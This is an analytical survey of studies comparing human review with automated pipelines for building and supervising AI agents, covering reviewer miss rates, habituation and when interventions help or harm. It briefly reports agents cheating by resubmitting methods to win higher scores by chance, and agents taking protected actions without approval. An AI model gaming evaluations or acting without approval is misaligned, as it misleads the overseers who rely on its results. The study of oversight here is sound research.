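Suppose two teams build the booking agent from the same request. One uses an automated pipeline, the other has two travel agents comment on every draft, and the second team's booking agent turns out better. The travel agents may have noticed mistakes that no program would have found, but their team may also have used a stronger model, taken a week longer, tried more versions or known the airline's refund rules. The AISD experiment is open to the last objection, because its reviewers may have known the reference use cases.

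### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison gives both pipelines the same model, running time, computing power and number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because the highest score among many drafts is partly due to luck. Suppose all drafts are equally good and the scoring error has a standard deviation of two points. The highest of four scores will then be about two points too high on average, and the highest of 150 about five points too high.

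Information is the hardest condition to equalise between reviewed and automated pipelines, because reviewers often know things that the request leaves out. If the whole gain comes from this knowledge, the developers could write it down once and run the pipeline without review. An experiment so needs two automated pipelines, one given only the request and one also given the reviewer's knowledge in writing. The difference in performance between these two shows the value of the information. Any further gain in the reviewed pipeline comes from a person reviewing the drafts.

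Reviewers' time also costs money, and an hour of expert review can cost as much as many hours of running an automated pipeline. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that evaluations often ignore the burden on people who work with agents, and that no standard measure of this burden exists.

### One hour, divided in different ways

*A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (Daull, Bellot and colleagues, 2025) compares pipelines that were given equal time. Its system, CollabToolBuilder, writes small Python tools that expand the title and abstract of a scientific article into a full text. One agent specifies the next tool, a second writes and tests it, a third accepts it or sends it back, and a fourth stores it in a library. Before or after each step, a person can change the prompt, choose between drafts, edit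 the result or answer in place of the model.

Ten young data scientists, only one of them an expert on language models, guided the system in 60-minute sessions. The researchers ran each mode three times:

| Mode | Average score | Best score | Code candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes of automation | 36.8 | 38.8 | 360 |
| 60 minutes of human guidance | 33.5 | 34.1 | not given |
| 30 minutes of guidance, then 30 of automation | 42.3 | 54.9 | 180 |
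| 50 minutes of guidance, then 10 of automation | 46.9 | 59.2 | 60 |
| 10 minutes of automation | 29.8 | 33.5 | 60 |

Using human guidance and automation in succession worked much better than using either alone. Extra attempts can't explain the improvement, because the best mode produced only a sixth as many code candidates as full automation.

Human review may help because people supply information the agents lack. The participants knew which databases the system could reach and where to find the access keys, while the agents wasted attempts on unavailable software libraries. After one participant supplied the missing details, the coding agent wrote valid requests on its next attempt. A configuration file with those details might have helped the automated mode just as much.

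Each mode was also run only three times. If the best score is the highest of the three, the other two runs with 50 minutes of guidance averaged about 40.8, still above the best fully automated run. With 30 minutes of guidance, the other two averaged 36.0, about the same as full automation, so that mode's lead comes from one good run.

The score measures how closely the generated article resembles a real one on the same subject. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

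similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The total score is a weighted sum of the similarities for the outline, titles and content, plus measures of length and coverage. It doesn't measure whether the article is true, so a text full of false statements about the right topics could score well. A good article could score badly if its structure is unusual. The score was also meant to include the similarity of references, but the researchers could not yet measure it.

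CollabToolBuilder's automatic optimiser uses this same score to look for improvements, whereas the participants may have aimed for an article they considered good. This could explain why continuous guidance had the lowest score of the four 60-minute modes and why ten minutes of automation at the end helped so much. Fatigue may also have contributed, because participants often tired during long sessions. Daull and colleagues also noticed that early mistakes in feedback led to further errors.

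### How detailed the guidance has to be

A reviewer can set a general direction or specify the details. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches by having agents build benchmarks for other research agents. Developers learn little from a benchmark that current models already solve, so a low score for the models attempting it (the solvers) is a good sign. The benchmark-building agent ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. In each of ten rounds, it produced ten tasks with reference solutions and grading criteria, then revised them based on the solvers' results.

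For Rebuttal Bench, solvers have to judge whether the authors of a scientific paper have answered a reviewer's criticism. The table shows the solvers' scores on the best version that the agent produced with each kind of human feedback on the proposal:

| Human feedback on the proposal | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
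| Coarse: one sentence on the aim | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Fine-grained: detailed specification and selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The agent had no access to Nemotron's or Claude Opus 5's results, so it can't just have exploited the weaknesses of the other two models. The effect was smaller on Graveyard Bench, which tests whether a model proposes research ideas that earlier studies have refuted. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7 on it after coarse feedback and 84.4 after fine-grained feedback.

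The first row of the table is a poor control. Without feedback, the agent chose its own subject, so the first two rows differ in subject as well as in the one sentence of advice. A single run also served as the baseline for both benchmarks. The second and third rows share a subject, but the detailed specification came with hand-picked sources, so the sources, the instructions or both could have caused the 41-point drop for Muse Spark.

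Impossible or broken tasks would also produce low scores. To screen them out, Muse Spark judged each version for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and rejected any version that failed on one of these. In one round it rejected the version of Rebuttal Bench with the lowest score so far, 47.4, because the tasks were not feasible. This check is useful, but the same model wrote, attempted and judged the tasks, so it may have missed its own mistakes.

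The study's test of feedback during the work has better controls. In SilentTrain Bench, solvers repair faults in training code that worsen results without causing an error message. After five rounds, Muse Spark still scored above 92 and the agent seemed stuck. Li and colleagues then split the run into two copies. One continued alone, while the other received three pieces of human advice: give the solvers a job that takes several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade the repaired program by how it behaves.

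Muse Spark ended at 64.2 on the copy with advice and 88.1 on the copy without it, and Nemotron ended at 48.8 and 83.8. Both copies had the same model, sources and history, so the advice is the most likely cause of the difference. However, each copy ran only once, and the researchers did not try advice from a second model. A team whose work on the booking agent has stalled could run the same test by copying the project and having a reviewer comment on only one copy.

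### Gains with simulated partners

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, varied how much authority the human has. Their 397 tasks cover retail, telecoms, airlines, coding, research and bargaining. The human takes part while an agent carries out a task, so most of the results concern agents in use. The coding and research tasks are closer to design review, because the human can correct an unfinished product. The benchmark defines five levels of participation:

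| Level | Name | Human's part |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Full automation | None |
| A2 | Minimal input | Answers at a few key points |
| A3 | Equal partnership | Works back and forth with the agent |
| A4 | Agent-assisted | Leads the work, with the agent's help |
| A5 | Human-driven | Stays involved throughout, with the agent on call |

The researchers tested A1, A3 and A4 using GPT-4.1 to simulate the humans and judge the results. Real people only checked a sample of the scenarios.

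Across five models, the average task completion rate was 8.4 percentage points higher when the model worked as an equal partner with a simulated human than when it was fully automated. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points and GPT-4.1-mini 13.7, compared with about 9 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3. The two models that gained most belong to the same family as the simulated human and the judge, which may have favoured them.

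Llama-3.1-8B did not benefit from a human partner. Its success rate on coding tasks stayed at 1.7%, even though the simulated human took 41% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4 completed none of the research tasks with or without a partner. It delivered a proposal in 87% of them but hardly consulted the human first, which is apparently why having a partner did not help. Human participation therefore helps only if the agent asks for help and can use it.

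The two conditions did not have equal information. In one airline task, the user wanted economy seats, but the agent working alone could not ask and kept the booking in business class. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that users in the service tasks hold key information, and compared all three levels only on coding and research, where the agent has the specification from the start. GPT-4.1's success rate rose as follows:

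| Tasks | A1 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

At A4, the simulated human volunteered prepared information at a fixed point. With this help, the agent solved 27 tasks it had failed at A3, but failed 13 it had solved at A3. The researchers attribute these failures to help that came too early or distracted the agent.

GPT-4.1's reported "rescue rate", the share of failed automated tasks that succeeded with a partner, was 28.1%. Some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second automated attempt, which the comparison does not control for. The rate also excludes tasks that succeeded alone but failed with a partner. On 31 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 with a partner completed two that it had failed alone, but failed four of the five that it had completed alone.

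The best kind of help depended on the task. When a task had a hidden requirement, clarification before the agent committed to an approach corrected 29% of GPT-4.1's failures, compared with 17% for feedback on its output. When a task needed repeated checking, feedback corrected 31% and clarification 14%. Reviewing use cases and trying a prototype might differ in a similar way, though these tests used neither.

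On 35 tasks that required authorisation, equal partnership raised the share of safe runs by 26.9 points on average, or about nine tasks per model. A run counted as safe if the agent took no protected action without human approval. In full automation nobody could give approval, so any run with a protected action counted as unsafe, even if the action was correct. Runs would also have counted as safe if the simulated human had approved every request, so the result shows that agents usually asked before acting, but not that the human caught any errors.

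Changing the simulated human's manner also altered GPT-4.1's success rate, by up to 22 points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining. These differences are larger than the average gain from participation, so the benefit with real people could be much larger or smaller.

### Removing experts from a medical pipeline

In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) worked with real specialists. GUIDE is an agent system for updating medical guidelines. It searches for studies, selects the relevant ones, extracts their data, rates the evidence and drafts a recommendation. At several steps, two agents work separately, and an AI reviewer refers any disagreement to a specialist. The specialist can also step in at any time with instructions, which an assistant agent turns into commands.

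The researchers tested GUIDE on 12 questions from eye-care guidelines by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England. They then compared the results with those of a fully automated version:

| Measure | Full GUIDE | Automated version |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies included | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Included studies that were relevant | 84.6% | 66.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 98.0% | 85.3% |
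| Ratings of certainty that matched NICE's | 86.1% | 68.8% |
| Recommendations fully consistent with NICE's | 83.3% | 50.0% |

In the automated version, the researchers removed the AI reviewer and the assistant as well as the specialist, leaving a single GPT-4.1 agent at each step. Even without human help, a second agent can find studies or numbers that the first one missed. To measure the specialist's contribution separately, the researchers could have kept both agents and the AI reviewer and let another model settle the disagreements.

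Some details do suggest that the specialists' review helped. The two agents disagreed about 22 articles, and 21 of the specialists' decisions on these matched the original guidelines. When a trial's report contained the word "sealed", the agents also tended to assume that the trial had properly concealed which treatment patients would get. The specialists noticed that the report lacked the other details needed to support this. However, the specialists had over ten years' experience in their fields and may already have known NICE's recommendations.

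All the remaining errors in data extraction were missing numbers. The AI reviewer flagged only mismatches between the two agents, so it did not flag these omissions and the specialists could not correct them.

Lin and colleagues also used GUIDE to update a real recommendation about lenses for cataract patients. Its first search returned 9,740 records, which two specialists cut to 1,111 by restricting the types of study. The update took 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of the specialists' work. A group working without GUIDE took 23 days. Fifteen outside experts, who didn't know where each recommendation came from, rated the GUIDE version 3.73 out of 5 and the other group's 3.87. The difference was not significant, though a panel this small could easily miss a real one. The test had no fully automated version, so it supports using agents to save experts' time but can't show how much the experts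 improved the agents' work.

### Automated search for a better design

The main alternative to human review is to let software find a good design by trial and error. Developers decide what may vary, such as the prompt, the number of agents or the limit on repairs. A program runs the agent on test tasks with one combination of these settings, records the score and uses the results to choose the next combination. The developers should then check the best-scoring combination on tasks that the search did not use, because its score in the search is partly luck.

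Daull and colleagues tuned CollabToolBuilder's automatic mode with an optimisation program called Optuna, running 200 trials that varied the prompts, the agents' configuration and other settings. They found, for instance, that allowing more than three automatic repairs brought no significant gain. Even after this tuning, an hour in automatic mode scored ten points less than the best hybrid mode. Optuna could change only settings, and the researchers suggest that a language model could also revise the agents' code.

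Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents much more freedom in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. These agents also worked by trial and error, but they searched for ways to train models rather than for prompts or agent designs. Their task was to reduce ten known failures in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results. They never saw the test questions, and the system rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

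For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, while the researchers tried about four. The researchers had up to eight hours for an idea but could not revise it after seeing results. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, and note that picking the best of 150 noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards.

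The comparison looks less one-sided when cost is considered. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour, not counting the graphics processors, while a researcher cost 150 dollars an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about 960 dollars, and eight hours of one researcher's time cost 1,200. A team with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer 150 automated attempts to one untested human idea.

A second experiment comes closer to testing human guidance. Thirty runs started from a researcher's idea and 30 from a direction the agents chose themselves, with the same model, training budget and tests. The two groups performed the same. Giving five agents different human ideas did not help either. However, the agents in both groups could read the same literature, which may already have contained much of what the researchers had to offer. The researchers also gave advice only at the start and never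 reviewed a result, whereas Li and colleagues found the clearest benefit when a person advised an agent that was already stuck.

The two studies also had different goals. Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve scores on benchmarks that people had already chosen and checked. Li and colleagues' agent had to decide what a good benchmark would contain, so detailed human guidance could change the goal itself. For the booking agent, automated search might be enough to reduce double charges, because a program can count them. Such a search is less suited to deciding how much travellers want to know about fare conditions.

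Agents need some supervision even when their goal is measurable. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, although none of it affected the methods they reported. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on another measurable problem, finding ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

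*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closest to comparing people and models under equal conditions. Models and 24 experts designed experiments for eight AI development tasks, with the same limits on time and computing power. The same coding agent carried out all the experiments without being told whether a person or a model had designed them. The best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an attempt by an expert.

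The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The study therefore shows that a model can replace an expert on such tasks, but it does not show whether expert review would improve the model's plans. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks whose results are quick and easy to check.

### Judgement without a test to rely on

Developers also have to decide which ideas are worth trying before they have any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied this with model-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

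The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference in 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. Most of the other models were not clearly better than guessing. Researchers agreed with each other in an estimated 77% of cases, based on comparing each preference with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals.

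This is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions, and Baig and colleagues then selected the clearer cases. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, the benchmark measures agreement with people's preferences, not whether the preferred research would succeed, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right.

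*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by models with the papers that researchers in the same fields later published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of the papers, mainly because the models were worse at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. But the benchmark has a similar limitation. It rewards proposals for resembling published papers, so a useful idea that nobody pursued would not count.

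The objection has less force when people are going to use the product. If travellers want to see the fare conditions before they pay, an agent that shows the conditions is better for them, regardless of how a model would rate it. A reviewer who represents the users well can supply a standard that the automated pipeline lacks. The objection has more force for research proposals, because experts may be wrong about which ones will work.

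### Reliability and usability

Most of these experiments measure the quality of a result, which is not the same as reliability. They also say very little about usability:

| Study | Evidence on reliability | Evidence on usability |
|---|---|---|
| Daull and colleagues | Three runs per mode | None |
| Li and colleagues | One run per setting, checked with other solvers | None |
| Wu and colleagues | One run per task, with a separate safety measure | Length of conversations with simulated users |
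| Lin and colleagues | Questions from several medical specialties | Experts' time |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without | None |

A higher average can come with less consistent results. In CollabToolBuilder, the hybrid mode, with 50 minutes of guidance, produced better articles than continuous guidance but apparently varied more from run to run, though three runs are too few to be sure. Its best run scored 12 points above its average, while the best run with continuous guidance scored less than one point above that mode's average.

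GUIDE extracted data less accurately in other areas of medicine, even with specialists involved. On 20 questions from four such areas, extraction accuracy fell from 98% to 81%, though the system still included 89% of the relevant studies. Lin and colleagues did not run the automated version on these questions, so it is unclear whether the specialists made the system more robust.

None of the five studies asked the intended users how satisfied they were with the finished system. The outside experts rated the medical content of GUIDE's recommendation, not the system's ease of use. Daull and colleagues mention that experts found a set of tools for dealing with marine pollution useful, but give no measurements.

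More human participation can make a system less convenient without making it more accurate. In the airline task from *HAS-BENCH*, the agent booked the correct economy flights at both A3 and A4, but the conversation at A4 took 50% more turns. GPT-4.1 played the traveller in both conversations, so the result doesn't show whether real travellers would find the additional questions reassuring or annoying.

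## When does human review fail, and where is it worth the time?

Suppose a coding agent adds refunds to a booking system. The automatic tests pass, a developer reads the code for six minutes and approves it, and the feature goes live with an error in how it handles cancelled charges. The team will count the feature as reviewed, although the review did not improve it.

### How many faults reviewers catch

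*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how often people overlook such errors. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent for six small tasks. In two tasks, the agent delivered code with a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the automatic checks. In two others, the code had a defect that made the checks fail, and in the last two it was correct. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

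Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In the other 43, they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading finds more faults. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them the results of their first three solutions. They had also had more practice by then, but showing reviewers what they missed is easy enough to be worth trying.

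People do not do much better with agents that browse the web. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged an agent's finished answers using one of three displays. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so differences in question difficulty may explain some of the gap.

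Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's procedure looked reasonable. In an earlier round, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. The researchers then built a new interface around a list of requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

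Reviewers are especially likely to miss problems that nobody asked them to look for. In 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems in AI-written code that the task had not mentioned. One of them noticed that any user could change another user's profile.

### Approval without inspection

Some reviewers approve work because the tests have passed. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers found agents' code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

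Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenth, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while average code comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

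Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which is consistent with a backlog. But they did not measure code quality, and all four main agents received updates during the period. Better code would justify more approvals and fewer comments, so the reviewers may have been right to trust the agents more.

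Believing that a model wrote the code does not seem to make reviewers careless. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code written entirely by people, with some passages labelled as written by a model. Reviewers scrutinized the labelled passages as closely as the others and spent more time on them. But the sessions lasted an hour, so they can't show what happens after months of uneventful reviews.

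A visible failure may restore attention, but perhaps not for long. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study dealt with a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with failed checks, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the overall success rate was almost the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

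Often nobody reviews AI-generated code. *Who Approved This?* (2026) cites a study in which most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that people who get involved often steer the agent instead of examining the code independently. Human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code written by people.

### Missing expertise and mistaken feedback

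Programming skill made a large difference in the silent-defect experiment. Beginners dealt with 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers with 39.1% and advanced ones with 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference, so knowing how to delegate work to an agent apparently does not make someone better at checking that work.

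Each of those tasks involved a single function. Judging the design of an agent system is probably harder, because the reviewer has to foresee how the prompts, tools and agents will affect one another. A traveller may approve a diagram of the booking agent's components without understanding it. There seem to be no comparable figures for design reviews.

People who use a system may know things that its programmers don't. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested model reviewers on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function divided an annual insurance premium by 365 days even in a leap year, and another applied a flat tax rate where the law uses brackets. The models caught between 0% and 100% of such faults, depending on how obscure the convention was and which model did the review. Claude found all five textbook programming errors in every run. Each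 experiment had only five functions, but the results suggest leaving textbook errors to models and having people who know the field check its conventions. These people may not need to read code, since an insurance clerk could spot the wrong premium on a sample bill.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these carry over into later work as readily as an agent's. Daull and colleagues' CollabToolBuilder system stores people's comments and adds some of them to the agents' prompts in later cycles. This saves reviewers from repeating correct instructions, but a wrong instruction may also affect each new tool. Developers can limit the damage by recording where every instruction came from, so that they can withdraw a wrong one and recheck the parts that relied on it.

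### When tests and reviewers miss the same faults

Teams often treat tests and human review as two separate safety nets. How much the second adds depends on whether it catches what the first lets through:

share of faults remaining = share missed by tests × share of those that reviewers also miss

Suppose a program has 100 faults, tests miss 30% of them, and reviewers miss 40%. If the misses are independent, reviewers overlook 40% of the 30 faults that got past the tests, and 12 remain. But if reviewers miss 80% of what the tests miss, 24 remain:

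| Share of the tests' misses that reviewers also miss | Faults remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 40% (independent misses) | 12 |
| 61% (rate in the silent-defect experiment) | 18 |
| 80% | 24 |
| 100% (same as no review) | 30 |

The reviewers in the third row can still have an overall miss rate of 40%. They would catch 60 of the 100 faults, but the tests would already have found 54 of those, so only six would be new. A team that measured its reviewers on all 100 faults would greatly overestimate how many new faults they catch.

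The 61% from the silent-defect experiment can be used in this formula unadjusted, because every silent defect had already passed the automatic checks. The 30% is invented, and a team would have to measure both numbers for its own system. It can estimate how often its reviewers catch faults that pass the tests by planting such faults and counting how many the reviewers find.

Reviewers are likely to miss some of the same faults that tests miss. Subtle faults are hard for both to catch, and a developer who takes a passed test as proof won't look further. Telling reviewers what the tests do not cover should help them look in the right places, but adding comments from a model may not. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which reviews written by a model drew expert developers' attention to more low-severity problems, but the experts did not find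 more high-severity ones or save time.

### How to spend a limited hour

Since people can't check everything, somebody has to decide what they should check. Daull and colleagues formulate this as an optimisation problem. Each possible review i has an expected benefit Sᵢ and takes tᵢ minutes. Xᵢ is 1 if the person carries out the review and 0 if not. With T minutes available, the aim is to choose the reviews that

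maximise S₁X₁ + S₂X₂ + … + SₙXₙ, while t₁X₁ + t₂X₂ + … + tₙXₙ ≤ T

Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes for the booking agent, and the team guesses how many percentage points each review would add to the pass rate:

| Review | Minutes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Read failed trajectories | 40 | 8 points |
| Try the prototype | 30 | 7 points |
| Check the use cases | 20 | 6 points |
| Check the wording of messages | 10 | 2 points |

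Reading trajectories has the largest gain of any single review, but it isn't part of the best plan. The other three reviews together add 15 points, while trajectories and use cases take the same hour and add 14. The calculation simply adds the gains, but correcting the use cases may remove some of the problems that a person would have found in the prototype.

The rule's second condition is that a person should step in only where an agent's chance of doing its task correctly falls below a minimum, which depends on the risk. A payment agent that is right 95% of the time may need review, while an agent that writes greetings may not need it even if it is right only 85% of the time.

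The rule requires numbers that are hard to find. Daull and colleagues suggest using past interventions to estimate the benefits, but in their system people set the triggers by hand or used simple heuristics. Their experiment with human guidance therefore did not test whether following the rule uses time better than a fixed schedule.

Choosing well which answers people review can save a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work, and the second needed 29.6%. One possible reason is that the second system was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful.

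### Why a likely failure may not deserve attention

Whether a run is worth a person's time depends on whether the person can help, as well as on how likely the agent is to fail. Suppose two runs of the booking agent each have an 82% chance of failure. In one, the agent can't find the fare conditions, and a person could show it the right page. In the other, the flight has sold out and nobody can book it. A rule that calls a person whenever the risk exceeds 70% will waste that person's time on the second run.

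Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the benefit of an intervention as a difference between two expected results, with all costs included:

benefit = expected result with the intervention − expected result if the agent continues

The probability of failure describes only the second term. To measure both terms, the researchers used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They replayed an agent's run up to a certain point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and stopping. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and stopping was the best in 48%.

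A risk score can mix runs that a person could rescue with hopeless ones. Calibration adjusts the score so that, for example, 80% of the runs rated at 80% fail, but this kind of rescaling leaves the runs in the same order, so the rescuable and hopeless runs stay mixed. Training the predictor on the results of interventions instead of on failures reduced the average loss, compared with always making the best choice, from 0.51 to 0.09.

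The researchers then tested the method on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when the controller asked for help. A controller that reacted to the risk of failure handed over 48% of the tasks, with a success rate of 37%. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, with a success rate of 45%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%.

No people took part in these tests. The helper was either a stronger model or an expert program that could solve the tasks. On two benchmarks of reasoning questions, the model only checked its own answers, and the gains were small. The principle still applies to design review. In the AISD experiment, for example, more feedback on the voice assistant had little value because GPT-3.5 couldn't build the assistant.

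### When an interruption does harm

An intervention can also spoil work that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe the balance with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. The change in the success rate is

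p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention raises the expected success rate only if p, the agent's failure rate, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failures it rescues and d is the share of successes it disrupts. In a pilot test on 50 ALFWorld tasks, an agent failed about 89% of the time. Intervention rescued 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, so it would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The expected change was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. For an agent that fails only 40% of the time, the same rates would lower success by about 29 points.

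The pilot is a useful idea, but 50 tasks may be too few when the agent rarely succeeds. This agent succeeded in only about 11% of the pilot runs, so the estimate of how often intervention disrupts a success is based on very few cases.

When a small model predicted that an agent would fail, the system intervened by either undoing the agent's last action or adding a warning. Given a failing and a successful example, the model rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet on questions that required combining several sources, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% and left another's unchanged at 70%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, where agents often gave up a correct answer and started an unnecessary search.

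Even perfect prediction would have added only about 4 to 8 points on these questions. Letting the agent finish two attempts and always choosing the better one would have added 7 to 11 points. This suggests that it is better to let an agent finish a draft before anyone comments on it, at least when a second draft is easy to produce.

A human reviewer should rescue more runs than this model, because a person can explain what is wrong, while the standard warning indicated only that failure was likely. More detail doesn't always help, though. When a model wrote specific explanations, one agent's success rate rose from 50% to 54%, still below the 57% it reached without any intervention, and another's fell from 37% to 25%.

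Reviewing a finished list of use cases does not interrupt an agent mid-task, but the reviewer may still replace a correct entry with a wrong one. Developers can count these errors by comparing versions of the product built with and without the reviewer's changes. If the changes repair 12 use cases and break five, the net gain is seven, and a team that records only the repairs will overestimate how much the review helped.

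### Measuring what one human turn adds

Comparing whole projects doesn't show which comments were useful. *From Tasks to Turns* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to examine a single human turn, which is one instruction and the work that follows it until the next instruction.

The method uses two saved states of a project, called checkpoints. Checkpoint A comes before the instruction, and checkpoint B comes after the agent has acted on it. The researchers restore each state in turn and let the agent finish the task alone, with the same model, budget and stopping rules. They then compare the quality of the two results (Q) and the number of tokens that the agent needed to finish (T):

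change in quality = Q at B − Q at A

ratio of remaining work = T at B / T at A

Suppose a user tells the booking agent's developers to include baggage in the price. If a coding agent satisfies 14 of 20 use cases when it continues from A and 16 when it continues from B, the turn is associated with a gain of two use cases. If the agent needs 40,000 tokens from A and 20,000 from B, half as much work remains.

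At first sight, most human turns did not help. In 506 comparisons from 85 sessions with real users, quality rose in 49, fell in 48 and stayed the same in 409. Among those 409, the agent used over 20% fewer tokens in 112 and over 20% more in 128.

That conclusion would go too far, because the state at B also contains the agent's own work since A. The researchers state that the difference is not the causal effect of the instruction. To isolate that effect, they would have to continue from A twice, once with the instruction and once without it. When they repeated runs from the same checkpoint in other experiments, the number of tokens used could easily differ by a factor of two or more between two runs, so a single difference of 20% is weak evidence of an effect. The score can also stay the same when the work improves in a way that the acceptance criteria don't measure, such as a clearer explanation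 of the fare rules.

Developers could still use the method to estimate the benefits in the time-allocation rule. They would need to resume from each checkpoint several times, average the results for one kind of review, such as comments on use cases, and record how many minutes the reviewer spends, since the method counts only the models' tokens.

### What companies do

Pan and colleagues collected 306 survey responses between July and October 2025, analysed the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use, and studied 20 cases through interviews. Only 31 of the 86 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of those, 74% relied on human evaluation, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules (respondents could choose more than one). Because the sample is so small, the true share for human evaluation could be anywhere from about 59% to 90%, even if the 31 were a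 random sample.

All the interviewed teams that used model judges combined them with human review. In two cases, the judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the confident ones. The random sample can reveal errors the judge made with high confidence, which a team that read only the low-confidence answers would miss. Many teams also limit how many steps an agent can take without human intervention. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

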